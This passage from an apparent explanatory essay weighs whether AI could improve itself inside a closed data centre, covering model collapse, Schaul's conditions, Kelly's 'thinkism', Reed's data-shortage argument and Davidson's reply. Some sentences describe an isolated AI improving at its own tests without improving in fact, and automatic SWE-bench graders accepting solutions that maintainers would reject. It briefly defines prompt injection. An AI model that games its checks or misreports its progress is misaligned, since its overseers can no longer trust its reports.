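log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b)

bits about where the mark is. With 1,024 positions, looking at half of them gives 5.5 bits, and looking at them all gives ten. The record contained ten bits about the position from the start, and a bigger budget only made more of them available.

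### Usable information

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a general way to measure what a particular reader can get out of some data. Let *V* be the set of prediction methods the reader is able to run. The usable information that data *X* hold about an answer *Y* is then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

*H_V(Y | X)* is the reader's average surprise at the true answer after seeing the data, using the best method in *V*. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability the reader gave to the true answer. *H_V(Y)* is the average surprise when predicting without the data. Usable information is *H_V(Y)* minus *H_V(Y | X)*, which measures how much the data help. If *V* contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information.

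Factoring shows that a system can have all the information that determines an answer and still be unable, in practice, to work it out. Anyone with a little patience can find that 8,051 is 83 times 97. But if someone multiplies two well-chosen prime numbers of about 300 digits each, no published method would let ordinary computers recover them from the product in a human lifetime, though nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. The product still fully determines its factors, so in Shannon's sense someone who knows the product has no uncertainty about them.

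Suppose the question is whether a certain binary digit of the number's smaller factor is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely. A reader who can't factor the number gives each answer a probability of one half, so the surprise is one bit whether or not the reader sees the number, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For a reader who can factor it, seeing the number reduces the surprise from one bit to zero, so the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

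Now suppose that a far more powerful machine factors the number and writes the two factors next to it. The weaker reader can check them with a single multiplication and read off the digit. For that reader, the usable information has risen from zero to one bit, although nobody has learned anything new about the outside world and the mutual information is still one bit. A closed system could improve in the same way, by working out results slowly, storing them, and training a successor that has them available at once.

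### Structure that computation brings out

How much usable information data contains depends on the question being asked. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much a learner with limited computing power can learn from data, whatever the question. They start from the strange answers that classical measures of information give. By those measures, for example, AlphaZero learns next to nothing on its way to superhuman play, because it starts with only short rules and a short learning algorithm.

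Finzi and colleagues build on the idea of describing data with a model that captures its patterns and a list of whatever the model fails to predict. The *epiplexity* of the data is the amount of information in the model that makes the two together shortest, among the models the learner has the computing power to use. The rest of the information is noise to that learner. Epiplexity is low for a page of random passwords, which has no pattern to learn, and for a very repetitive text, which has only a simple one. It is higher for the code of a working algorithm. To estimate epiplexity roughly, Finzi and colleagues plot a model's prediction error during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level.

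Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, epiplexity can grow a great deal through computation alone. In Conway's Game of Life, the cells of a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules, which produce shapes that travel and collide in regular ways. A learner with unlimited computing power could follow every cell without knowing about the shapes, but a limited learner predicts better if it learns how they behave. Running the simulation therefore gives the limited learner something useful to learn that it did not have from the rules alone.

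Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts and doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with a given task. This matters a lot for a closed system, because it could fill its memory with regularities that might hold only in simulated worlds.

### Models that only copy themselves

Researchers have also proved that self-training leads to decay, but their theorems apply to a particular kind of closed system, in which each generation of a model learns to imitate the output of the one before.

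Zenil's paper is the most ambitious attempt to turn this into a limit on self-improvement. The first version concluded that a language model inevitably decays if the share of fresh data in its training approaches zero and the rest comes from the model itself. The revised version replaces this conclusion with several narrower results.

Suppose that a model produces text with probabilities *Q*, and that its successor, with probabilities *R*, learns to predict that text. The successor's average surprise is H(Q) + D(Q‖R), where H(Q) is the unpredictability of the text and D(Q‖R) measures how far *R* is from *Q*. Only the second term depends on the successor, and its minimum is zero, reached when *R* equals *Q*, so the best possible successor trained this way is an exact copy of the original model.

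Real training uses a finite sample, which makes things worse. Suppose a model chooses among a fixed set of outputs, each generation draws a sample of *N* outputs, and the next generation adopts the exact frequencies in that sample. An output that happens to be missing from one sample never returns. Zenil measures diversity by the chance that two random outputs differ, and shows that on average each generation keeps only a fraction 1 − 1/*N* of it. If each generation draws 100 outputs, half the diversity disappears in 69 generations. If each draws a million, this takes nearly 700,000 generations by the same formula, so in this simple model the decay is certain but can be extremely slow.

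Zenil also works out how much fresh data would prevent the decay. Suppose that in round *t* a share α_t of the next model comes from the true distribution and the rest from the current model. If sampling error is negligible, the fraction of the original error that remains is the product of all the factors (1 − α_t) so far. If the shares of fresh data are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the error is left after 99 rounds, and it eventually vanishes. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the error remains forever. Whether the error vanishes depends on whether the shares add up to infinity. With finite samples, it still vanishes if the shares add up to infinity and the samples grow fast enough that *N* times α_t increases without limit. So the share of fresh data can approach zero without any decay, contrary to the first version.

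These results depend on three assumptions: the successor only imitates, each generation's data replace the previous data, and nothing independent of the model selects among its outputs. Developers can drop any of these assumptions, for instance by keeping the old data or by training only on programs that pass a test. Zenil accepts that a game's rules, a proof checker or the measured speed of a program can guide improvement even if a model generates nearly all its own training data.

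Zenil does not count such systems as closed, because something outside the model's control decides what counts as success. This differs only in terminology from the definition used here, by which a chess program that plays against itself is closed, since it has the rules from the start and gets no outside information afterwards. Such a program can still improve. The theorem rules out improvement by pure imitation, a much smaller class than closed systems in this sense.

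Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed external evaluator, usually with people checking the results. One person classified the papers, and the survey could not cover AI companies' unpublished work. Still, it suggests that Zenil's worst case is unusual in practice.

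Zenil's argument is stronger for systems meant to improve at everything. The rules of chess never need to improve, but a system that is getting better at science has to keep inventing new tests. The more of its own tests it writes, the greater the risk that it only gets better at passing them.

### Schaul's conditions

Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind is more hopeful about closed systems. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), he argues that an agent in a closed system can master any capability an outside observer might want, as long as three conditions hold. Its feedback must be informative enough and agree with what the observer wants, its experience must be broad enough, and it must have enough capacity and computing power.

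The claim about "any capability" is consistent with the data processing inequality because it includes a condition on feedback. For example, a system learning to predict whether an untested drug works would need feedback that reliably marks its predictions right or wrong. That feedback would have to contain the result of the trial, which a closed system can't obtain unless the information it started with settles the question. The condition is much easier to meet in mathematics, because a proof checker is a short program that the system can contain from the start. Tasks such as writing a good legal brief fall between these cases. A system could start with a learned model of what human judges like and use it to rate any brief, but the ratings may match the judges' views less and less as the briefs become unlike those the model learned from.

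Coverage is also hard to guarantee when a system chooses its own exercises. It learns nothing from exercises that are too easy or hopelessly hard. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that self-play keeps working only if the learnable information in the data it generates increases from round to round. The system's exercises therefore have to improve along with its answers. A system that drifts towards a narrow set of exercises will not meet this condition, even with a perfect checker.

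Schaul mostly sets the third condition aside by assuming that capacity and computing power are not the bottleneck. That is reasonable when asking what closed systems can do in principle. But a real system has a fixed number of processors, and may reach the limit of what they can compute long before it has worked out everything that follows from what it knows.

### What a closed system can and cannot work out

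Mathematics is the clearest example of what a closed system can learn. Such a system can prove new theorems, solve games and factor large numbers, within limits. Yudkowsky accepts, for example, that no closed system should be able to work out the longest time a 100-state Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) can run before it stops. A closed system can also look for faster programs, including faster versions of itself, and for consequences that people have missed in the data it already has.

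Much AI research also requires no contact with the world outside the data centre. When a company trains a small model on stored data to test a new learning algorithm, the code, the data and the random numbers determine the result, apart from quirks of the hardware, so the experiment is a long calculation. Its result is information in the practical sense that the researchers could not have predicted it. A closed system could run thousands of such experiments and build a much better learner, but it could not find out whether that learner would do well at jobs that its stored tests don't represent.

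Contingent facts are different, because the world could have turned out either way and the system's starting data are compatible with both. If someone tosses a coin in another room, no successor will know how it landed, however many generations of improvement come first. Much practical knowledge is of this kind, such as how a new drug affects patients or what a customer will pay. Even a good learner can need a lot of outside information. Mahoney's list includes a rough estimate that people learn about a billion bits of knowledge, using brains specified by only about ten million bits of genetic information. By that estimate, at least 99% of what an adult knows is not in the genes.

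Some facts also follow from the data in principle, but no feasible calculation would reveal them. For example, the laws of physics may determine how a complicated molecule behaves, even though the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. A closed system can't learn such facts because the calculation is too long, whereas it can't learn the result of the coin toss because the data don't contain it. A faster algorithm might one day make the calculation feasible.

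A period of isolation could still help a system learn contingent facts much faster afterwards. If it used the time to get better at planning experiments, it might need to run only ten instead of 512, but it would still need the results of those ten.

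## The view that information is the limit

An AI that plans its experiments perfectly still has to run them. People who see information as the limit on self-improvement think that discovery is mostly trials, practice and dealings with other people, and that faster thinking barely speeds these up.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, rejects the idea that thought alone can solve problems, which he calls "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, a late 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he quotes a scenario in which a machine smarter than any human takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. A few hours later it has worked out how to design artificial proteins, and it orders some by email from a dozen laboratories. The proteins arrive two days later and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced machines. Kelly predicts that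 "not much" will happen the day after such a machine appears. He thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with work.

His main example is ageing. He argues that nobody could find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the published science, because it doesn't contain enough data. The missing data have to come from experiments on living things, which take days, months or years because the processes in cells take that long. A machine also couldn't study the records of past nuclear experiments and produce a working fusion reactor in a day. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but someone has to check them against the real process, which takes as long as that process does.

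Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science and ask questions that no human would. He is clearly right that new data on ageing arrive slowly, but he offers no evidence that the existing data are too few. Nobody knows how much an ideal reader could learn from the biology already published. His shorter restatement, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, adds that persistent or imaginative scientists often succeed where cleverer ones fail, but this doesn't show that the existing data are too few either.

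A simple formula extends the earlier example of a month's thinking and a year's trials. Suppose that waiting for experiments takes up a share *w* of a project's time and thinking takes up the rest. If thinking becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times as fast. However large *s* is, the result stays below 1/*w*. If half the time goes on waiting, even instant thought only doubles the speed of the project. To make it a hundred times as fast, waiting must take up less than 1% of the original time.

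*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues in effect that a better thinker can also shorten the wait for experimental results, by running experiments faster, making them smaller, running many at once and choosing more useful ones. Instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, for example, it could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber. With better sensors, an experiment on ten cells might reveal what now takes a million. One machine already performs 1,536 chemical experiments at once, using 23 nanolitres of each compound. A higher intelligence might also need only ten experiments to learn what a lower one learns from a thousand.

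These savings vary widely between problems. A fall from the top of the tower takes about 3.4 seconds, and a fall of a tenth of a millimetre takes less than 0.005 seconds, so shrinking this experiment makes it about 750 times as fast. Studies of ageing can't be shortened in this way. Researchers can study mice, which live for two or three years, but then they have to find out whether the results hold for people. Running 1,536 drug trials side by side takes far less time than running them in sequence, but the first result arrives no sooner than it would from a single trial.

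*Think Twice* has a better answer on ageing, which is that doctors may not need to understand it fully. If they could repair the damage faster than it builds up, people might live indefinitely even if nobody knew how cells age. That could take far fewer experiments, though *Think Twice* acknowledges that nobody knows whether it would.

The reply also tries to show that people overestimate how much data a conclusion requires. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels, which takes only about 168 bits to specify. But the participants had learned what Napoleon looked like years before, so the portrait only had to distinguish him from other people they could recognise, and picking one person out of a million takes just 20 bits.

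### Benthall's four factors

Kelly argues from examples. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, looks for a general reason why a system can't improve itself very far by its own efforts. His target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* describes the growth of a system's intelligence *I* with the equation

dI/dt = O / R.

*O* is the effort that goes into improving the system, and *R*, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is how strongly the system resists improvement. A system that works on itself contributes more effort as it becomes more intelligent. If *R* stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that *R* might rise too, for instance because the system finds the easy improvements first. If *O* and *R* both rise linearly with intelligence, the system eventually gains about the same amount of intelligence each year.

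He then asks what could improve a system's predictions, which he takes to be a central part of intelligence. He treats the system as a reasoner that starts with some beliefs and updates them by Bayes' theorem as data arrive. Four things determine how well it predicts:

- Accuracy, or how exactly it carries out the calculation. It can't do better than perfectly.
- Speed. It can't run faster than its hardware allows.
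- The prior, meaning what it believes before it sees any data. It has no intelligent way to improve this, because any reason to change it would have to come from data.
- Data. These have no upper bound, but the system can't collect them purely by its own effort, because it has to interact with whatever it wants to learn about.

Benthall lists the recalcitrance of data as unknown, because it depends on the environment. If new data become harder to find as the system improves, an intelligence explosion is unlikely, but he doesn't show that they do, and he says that his argument is not decisive.

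The limits on accuracy and speed matter only to a system that is close to them. The better way of sorting a million names shows how much a program can improve before it reaches a hardware limit. Benthall's claim about the prior is true by definition but misleading in practice. An AI's learning algorithm acts much like a prior, because it makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Researchers improve these algorithms by trying several on the same data and keeping the one that learns best. In Benthall's terms this counts as learning from data, but the company can use data it already stores, so it doesn't need to collect more.

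### Skill needs practice

Both Kelly and Benthall wrote before AI systems could do much of the programming at AI companies. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of the argument, starting from how current systems acquire their skills. Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, an AI governance institute, supposes for the sake of argument that AI will automate AI research. He argues that the resulting system would still need practice in the real world before it could cure Alzheimer's or design a drone the size of a mosquito.

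Reed's first premise is that AI systems become good at what they get to practise. If they were simply gaining general intelligence, he would expect their abilities to rise together. But in May 2026 he found that models could outscore law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law, and that they still lost at noughts and crosses. He also notes that companies add new skills by buying reinforcement learning environments, constructed tasks in which a model acts, receives a score and learns from it. According to one supplier, an engineer spends a week building each environment to fix a single failure. Reed doubts that anyone can reach superintelligence in every field by fixing failures one by one at this pace.

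Dwarkesh Patel explains in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) why this kind of training also needs human experts. The model attempts a task hundreds or thousands of times, a verifier checks which attempts are right, and training makes the model more likely to repeat those. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, but one that succeeds once in a million has only a 0.1% chance and will usually learn nothing. So companies first train the model on demonstrations by people who can already do the task. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and companies recruit for work as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files.

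All this shows that current systems need a great deal of practice. The tasks might require that much information, or the systems might be poor learners. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, leans towards the second explanation. People don't need a special training course for every program they use. He argues that robotics is mainly an algorithms problem, because a person can learn within hours to do useful work by operating an existing robot remotely. So the robot is good enough, and controlling it can't require very much information. Much of the evidence for Reed's first premise is therefore equally good evidence that the limit is intelligence.

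Patel tells a story that illustrates both reasons. A biologist said at a dinner that AI would struggle with part of her job, deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel sided with the biologist, because every laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and nobody will build a training programme for each small task in each laboratory. But a new human assistant would learn the task from a few corrections. The assistant needs information that is available only in that laboratory, but doesn't need much of it.

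### Commentary without the game

Reed's second premise is that AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. The internet contains plenty of text about running a company or winning an election, but it is mostly description, commentary and advice, and rarely records the steps someone took. Training a model on it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Being able to predict every word of a politician's biography would not enable a model to become president.

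Programming is the main exception, because code is both the record of the work and the work itself. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, companies would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing code. He thinks AI is in that position now for most other tasks.

He admits that this is partly a guess, and it is probably an exaggeration. Advice is a poor substitute for practice, but it contains some information. In the example of the 1,024 hypotheses, reading old results left only eight possibilities to test. A good manual might similarly rule out hundreds of bad ways to do a job, so that a trainee still has to practise but has far fewer methods to try.

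This matters for the third premise, that greater sample efficiency can't make up for the shortage. Reed thinks the record of such improvements is weak, and cites the analysts Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute much of the recent gain in efficiency to better data. His more fundamental reason is that even an enormous improvement is useless when there is no relevant data. For example, no AI company has data that would show which of several drone designs would help Ukraine's army most.

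The arithmetic is right. An algorithm that is a thousand times as efficient might need 1,000 demonstrations of a job instead of a million, but it can't learn from demonstrations that don't exist. However, needing fewer demonstrations also makes it easier to collect enough of them. Collecting a million demonstrations of every job would be a huge project, while 1,000 might take one company a few weeks. Reed's point is therefore strong for a system that stays inside the data centre, but much weaker for one that is allowed to collect a little data outside.

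### Practice without a referee

An AI might also get around the shortage by practising in a simulated world. Reed objects that a system can't tell whether it is improving at something it doesn't yet understand. He cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. He expects an isolated AI to keep improving at its own tests and to mistake this for superintelligence.

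His evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test in which models solve problems in real software projects. He reports that the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Suppose that a model passes 60% of the test and the maintainers would accept half of those solutions, or 30% of the total. If a new version passes 80% but the maintainers would reject all of the extra solutions, it is no better than the old one, and a system without access to the maintainers could not detect this.

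Very little outside feedback may be needed to correct such a mistake, though. If maintainers judged a random sample of 100 accepted solutions, developers could estimate the true acceptance rate to within about ten percentage points. This is much less practical for opening a restaurant or running for president, where a single judgement is very expensive or takes years.

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, another essay by Patel from 2026, describes a different obstacle, which arises even when success is easy to check. In programming, a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task in a thousand identical copies of the software. Patel thinks AI has improved more slowly at using ordinary websites because it can't practise this way. It is easy to tell whether an agent has ordered the right item, but a shop such as Amazon would soon block a thousand agents that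 kept trying the same checkout. Companies can get round this by building copies of the websites, and he expects rapid progress once AI can build them cheaply.

Nobody can build a copy of an election. A campaign makes thousands of decisions over many months and then wins or loses. The result conveys at most one bit of information in Shannon's sense, and nobody can rerun the campaign with one decision changed to find out whether it mattered. Campaigns also get signals such as polls and donations along the way, but these come from voters too, and a simulator couldn't produce them without already having a model of how voters behave. Patel says the same of starting a business or arguing a court case, and he concludes that an AI must be able to learn from scarce and ambiguous experience.

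Transformer describes the sceptics' view of simulation as a catch-22, in which models need realistic data to understand messy situations but can't produce that data until they understand them. But a system can sometimes build a simulation from a small amount of real experience. Patel cites EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari video games. After two hours on an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human beginner who had practised for as long, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. He speculates that future models could "dream" about a workplace in a similar way, but warns that the world is much harder to simulate than a game.

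### What only a market reveals

Reed's last premise, which he calls more speculative, is about data that nobody has produced yet. He takes it from the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier. Knowledge of what people want is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, who reveal it by what they do. Until a product goes on sale, no one has decided whether to buy it, so an AI company can't collect these decisions in advance. Reed suspects that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't predict them.

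He illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks preparing his strategy, and by about the fifth minute the other players have usually made it worthless. He expects a superintelligence that has just left the data centre to have much the same trouble. Reed also argues, crediting Herbie Bradley, that AI changes the work people need done. As it takes over some tasks, others become important, so even a perfect record of today's jobs would go out of date.

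The argument shows that no planner can get everything right in advance. But human managers don't know how customers will respond to a new product either, and the good ones make better guesses and correct their mistakes sooner. An AI could outdo every human manager in this way and still be wrong most of the time. In the board game, a player with long experience of other strategy games would also have to abandon the original plan, but would probably recover faster than Reed does. What customers want is also partly predictable from what they bought before, so a planner has to learn from the market only the part that past behaviour leaves open. That part is larger for a product like the first mobile phone than for a new brand of soap.

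### Scarce experts and slow cars

Some people who build training environments describe a shortage of expertise that fits Reed's account. Peter McIntyre, the chief executive of Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that human experts are the main bottleneck in his work. His company builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads. Designing the tasks takes experienced red-teamers, specialists in attacking systems to find their weaknesses, and the supply of them is limited. Recording experts at work doesn't solve the problem, because current training methods can't make much use of such unstructured data. McIntyre warns that a company that tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

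Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* similarly claims that AI progress is now limited by access to experts' tacit knowledge. Mechanize and Trajectory Labs both sell training environments, so they have an interest in saying that these are hard to make, but they are also in a good position to know. Their evidence is about current training methods, however, and a model that could learn from an ordinary recording would need far less of the experts' time.

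Self-driving cars are a longer-running example of a technology that has to improve through practice in the real world. According to Transformer, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero. Both improve through repeated rounds of trial and learning, but AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours, while self-driving cars have taken decades because safety and practical concerns limit how quickly each round can happen.

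The comparison shows how much slow feedback delays a learner that needs a lot of it. But driving may not require that much feedback, since teenagers learn with far less practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 times as much training data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's whole childhood. A better learner could presumably have shortened those decades.

But a company must also find out whether its car is safe enough, and even a perfect learner needs a lot of data for that. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. A car would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death before its makers could be 95% confident, from its driving record alone, that its death rate was no higher. A thousand cars that each drove 100,000 miles a year would take three years. Ten thousand would take less than four months, but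 few cities would admit 10,000 cars that nobody had shown to be safe. Near misses and simulated crashes can provide earlier evidence, if the makers have good reason to think they predict deaths.

### AI research and other work

Reed's premises apply to AI research much less than to most other work. AI researchers work on computers, so their work leaves a record of code, messages and experimental results, and many of their experiments need nothing from outside the data centre. Reed makes an exception for coding, where he notes that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. His essay is therefore compatible with a system that becomes extraordinarily good at AI research while remaining mediocre at medicine or politics.

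Reed goes further in an interview with Transformer, arguing that the need for data will slow the automation of AI research itself. This research takes many skills that people learn on the job, including judging which ideas deserve an experiment, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computer clusters. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads, or depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed also includes chip manufacturing. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, he says, AI companies would first need months of recordings. The first attempt would fail, and people would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks these obstacles could lengthen the whole process by several years.

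The TSMC example doesn't apply to an explosion driven by software alone, which by definition uses roughly the computers that already exist. Research judgement is a better example. Published papers mostly report what worked, and leave out the abandoned ideas and the reasons for abandoning them. A company can start recording its own staff's decisions of this kind, but it may not know for months whether a decision was good. Even Davidson, who expects an explosion, accepts in his Forethought paper that a lack of data could delay the automation of AI research.

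Reed and Patel also doubt that automated researchers could make the biggest discoveries. Reed told Transformer that they would probably be worse at inventing a new paradigm in particular. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover the algorithm behind that ability, which people have sought for most of a century. This is a reason for doubt, but inventors don't need to have the abilities they build into their machines. Programmers who were weak at chess wrote programs that beat grandmasters, because they could test each version and keep what worked. Automated researchers could test learning algorithms this way too, but it is harder to say whether they would think of the right ones.

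Self-improvement would also require knowing what to aim for. Reed argues that researchers are good at improving a score once they have one, but that AI companies depend on customers to show them which problems are worth solving. He quotes Bradley's warning against treating an AI laboratory as "a black box separate from the world". The warning applies most when the goal is a generally useful system. For example, a laboratory can find out by itself that a new model uses less computing power, but it has to hear from a hospital that the model doesn't help nurses.

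### Learning after release

Reed discusses an obvious objection to his argument, which is that the automated researchers could build and release a system that can't yet run a company but learns exceptionally fast from experience. It would then collect the missing data itself, as a clever person does in a new job.

He replies that nobody could perfect such a learning algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Human learning evolved on such a set, but researchers confined to a data centre wouldn't have one, so they couldn't judge which of two algorithms was better.

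This answer is weaker than the rest of Reed's case. A data centre holds a wide range of problems, including mathematics, programming, games, stored scientific data and the company's own research. The researchers could set some aside and see which algorithm learned them fastest. They couldn't be sure that the winner would also do best in a hospital or a factory, but Davidson thinks it would, because learning algorithms tend to carry over well from one subject to another. If in doubt, the company could try both algorithms in a few real workplaces for several weeks. Reed's reply shows that the researchers would need some contact with the outside world, but perhaps not much.

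How fast a good learner would improve after its release depends partly on how soon it finds out whether it succeeded at each task. Copies of an AI can pool what they learn. If a help-desk worker takes 30 calls a day, 250 days a year, ten thousand copies working at the same rate would take 300,000 calls in a day, as many as the worker takes in 40 years. On most calls, they would find out within minutes whether their advice helped, so they could master the job almost at once. If they managed companies instead, they would also learn from 10,000 cases, but they might wait five years to find out whether a strategy had worked. More copies can't shorten the first such wait. Kelly makes the same point about the slow metabolism of cells.

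Extra copies also bring diminishing returns. Patel expects the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a lot and the next 1,000 to learn less, and doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. This would slow the gains from a large release, but it also suggests that a moderate number of workplaces could supply most of the information about a common job.

The AI company still needs permission to use what its copies learn. Reed argues that firms with good records of real work have much more power than they realise, because AI companies can't do without them. If these firms refused to share, an AI company could build its own factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, or take over one industry after another and collect the data as the owner. Both would be slow and very expensive. He therefore expects progress to depend on winning customers and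 gathering data, and he thinks policymakers may be focusing too much on what AI companies do with their models in private.

He doesn't think this makes superintelligence impossible, or that the world is likely to look normal in 50 years. According to Transformer, the two camps mostly disagree about timing. One expects AI to begin transforming the world within months of starting to improve itself, and the other thinks it may take five years, 20 years or longer.

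Patel describes what the slower process might look like by the end of 2027. An AI would work alongside someone for a week, the person would approve or reject the result, and the company would build the lessons of each approved week into the model that everyone uses. As the model got better at tasks close to those it already knew, it could take on new work and learn from that too. Progress could still speed up, because a better model would attract more users and so gain more experience. But the learning would happen in offices, shops and laboratories, where people outside the AI companies could see it.

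## The view that better learning reduces the need for data

Patel describes an AI that learns on the job, one approved week at a time. Tom Davidson instead expects automated researchers to first invent a far more efficient way of learning, after which AI would pick up most jobs quickly. He writes in his Forethought paper that he tried hard to find a data shortage that would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating, but found only shortages that would slow it down.

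### Quantity, quality and coverage

Davidson sorts data shortages into three types, and credits Herbie Bradley with the idea. A company lacks *quantity* when it needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as extra programming exercises of the same difficulty. It lacks *quality* when its data show the right skill at too low a level, such as solutions to hard mathematics problems written by students instead of experts. It lacks *coverage* when nothing in its data shows the skill. For example, a company might own thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one.

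Greater sample efficiency helps most with quantity. It can't make up for a complete lack of coverage, which is Reed's main concern.

Davidson also divides the future into three phases, which he expects to overlap. First, companies scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. A software intelligence explosion follows, in which AI rapidly gets better at AI research inside a data centre while the amount of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. AI then spreads through the economy and learns thousands of jobs from data about each one.

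Davidson concedes the most about the period before the intelligence explosion. Shortages in the quantity and quality of data already reduce what companies gain from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Gaps in what the data covers could be a bigger problem, because there is plenty of code but few examples of good judgement about which experiments to run. If the skills that models gain from reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly to other tasks, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build training exercises for most parts of AI research. Davidson is confident about what would happen after AI learned to do this research, but much less confident about how soon it will learn.

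He counts the explosion as starting at "AI-human parity", when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. In a note to the Forethought paper, he guesses that people and AI together would by then do ten times as much thinking as people alone. If thinking accounts for about half of research progress and computing power for the rest, software would improve about three times as fast (10^0.5).

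Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter during the explosion itself. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate progress in software, which means reaching the same ability with less computing power and less data. A sceptic might object that researchers made this progress by running ever more experiments on ever more data, but Davidson replies that they can use the same data in every experiment. That is mostly right, though a company that used one set of tests to choose among thousands of algorithms would end up with some that merely suited those tests. It would occasionally need new problems, but not exponentially more of them.

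### Learning algorithms travel further than skills

Davidson's case depends on the difference between a trained network and the learning algorithm that produced it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm mastered both games by practising each. Engineers developed the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, and people now use it to study string theory. A physicist can't step into a doctor's job but could have learned medicine with the same brain.

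If Davidson is right, the uneven abilities Reed observes in current models are evidence only about trained networks, so they don't show that a better learning algorithm would work only on the tasks its inventors used.

Some of Davidson's examples are better than others. AlphaZero relies on exact rules and a clear winner, so its success at several board games is weak evidence about hospitals. The Transformer works with many kinds of data but has needed a great deal of each, and his argument needs an algorithm whose *efficiency* carries over from one kind to another. The brain is a much better example, because people learn unfamiliar subjects from little data. But people invented writing, mathematics and modern jobs, and presumably kept the versions that human brains could learn. An AI that learned differently would face tasks that had developed to suit human brains.

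AI companies would have an advantage over evolution because they could measure how well a learning algorithm transfers to new tasks and keep revising it. Davidson suggests developing one on programming and mathematics, then testing whether it also quickly learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and complicated government computer systems. Such tests would largely answer Reed's doubts about isolated researchers. However, computers usually give quick feedback and many jobs don't, so the tests might favour algorithms that depend on it.

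Davidson lists several ways AI might become as sample-efficient as people. Researchers could find better algorithms for training a model from scratch, though he admits it is unclear how much these have improved so far. They could also extend in-context learning, in which a model learns from the material in its context without changing its parameters. This is already far more efficient than training, but less flexible than human learning. Davidson expects that the extended version would have to use "neuralese", in which the model stores its intermediate thoughts as numbers instead of words. AI could also generate extra practice from a small amount of real experience, or search for an approach unlike current ones.

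Merely building bigger models would probably not be enough. Patel explains why in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, using a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law. It gives a model's prediction error as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants that researchers fitted to experiments. The term A/N^α is the error due to limited size, and B/D^β is the error due to limited data. With the published constants, the size term is about four-fifths of the data term in a model that makes the best use of its computing power. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.8 times as large without raising the total error. Because β is only about 0.28, this would cut the data it needs by a factor of 1.8^(1/0.28), or about eight. Patel rounds the figure to ten and points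 out that people are thousands to millions of times more efficient than current models. He concludes that they must be on a different curve altogether. That is bad news for anyone who hopes to reach human efficiency by scaling, but it also suggests that a much better way of learning exists for automated researchers to find.

### New techniques have no textbooks

Davidson admits that two problems would slow the explosion. He calls one of them the "paradigm tax". When AI first matched human researchers, it would still learn less efficiently than they do, and would make up for this with speed, numbers and knowledge. Much of its knowledge of AI research would come from human writing about current methods. Today's models understand the Transformer so well because they were trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it, as well as the original paper. No such material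 would exist for a replacement that AI had just invented. A system that had matched human researchers on the old methods might therefore do worse than them on the new one.

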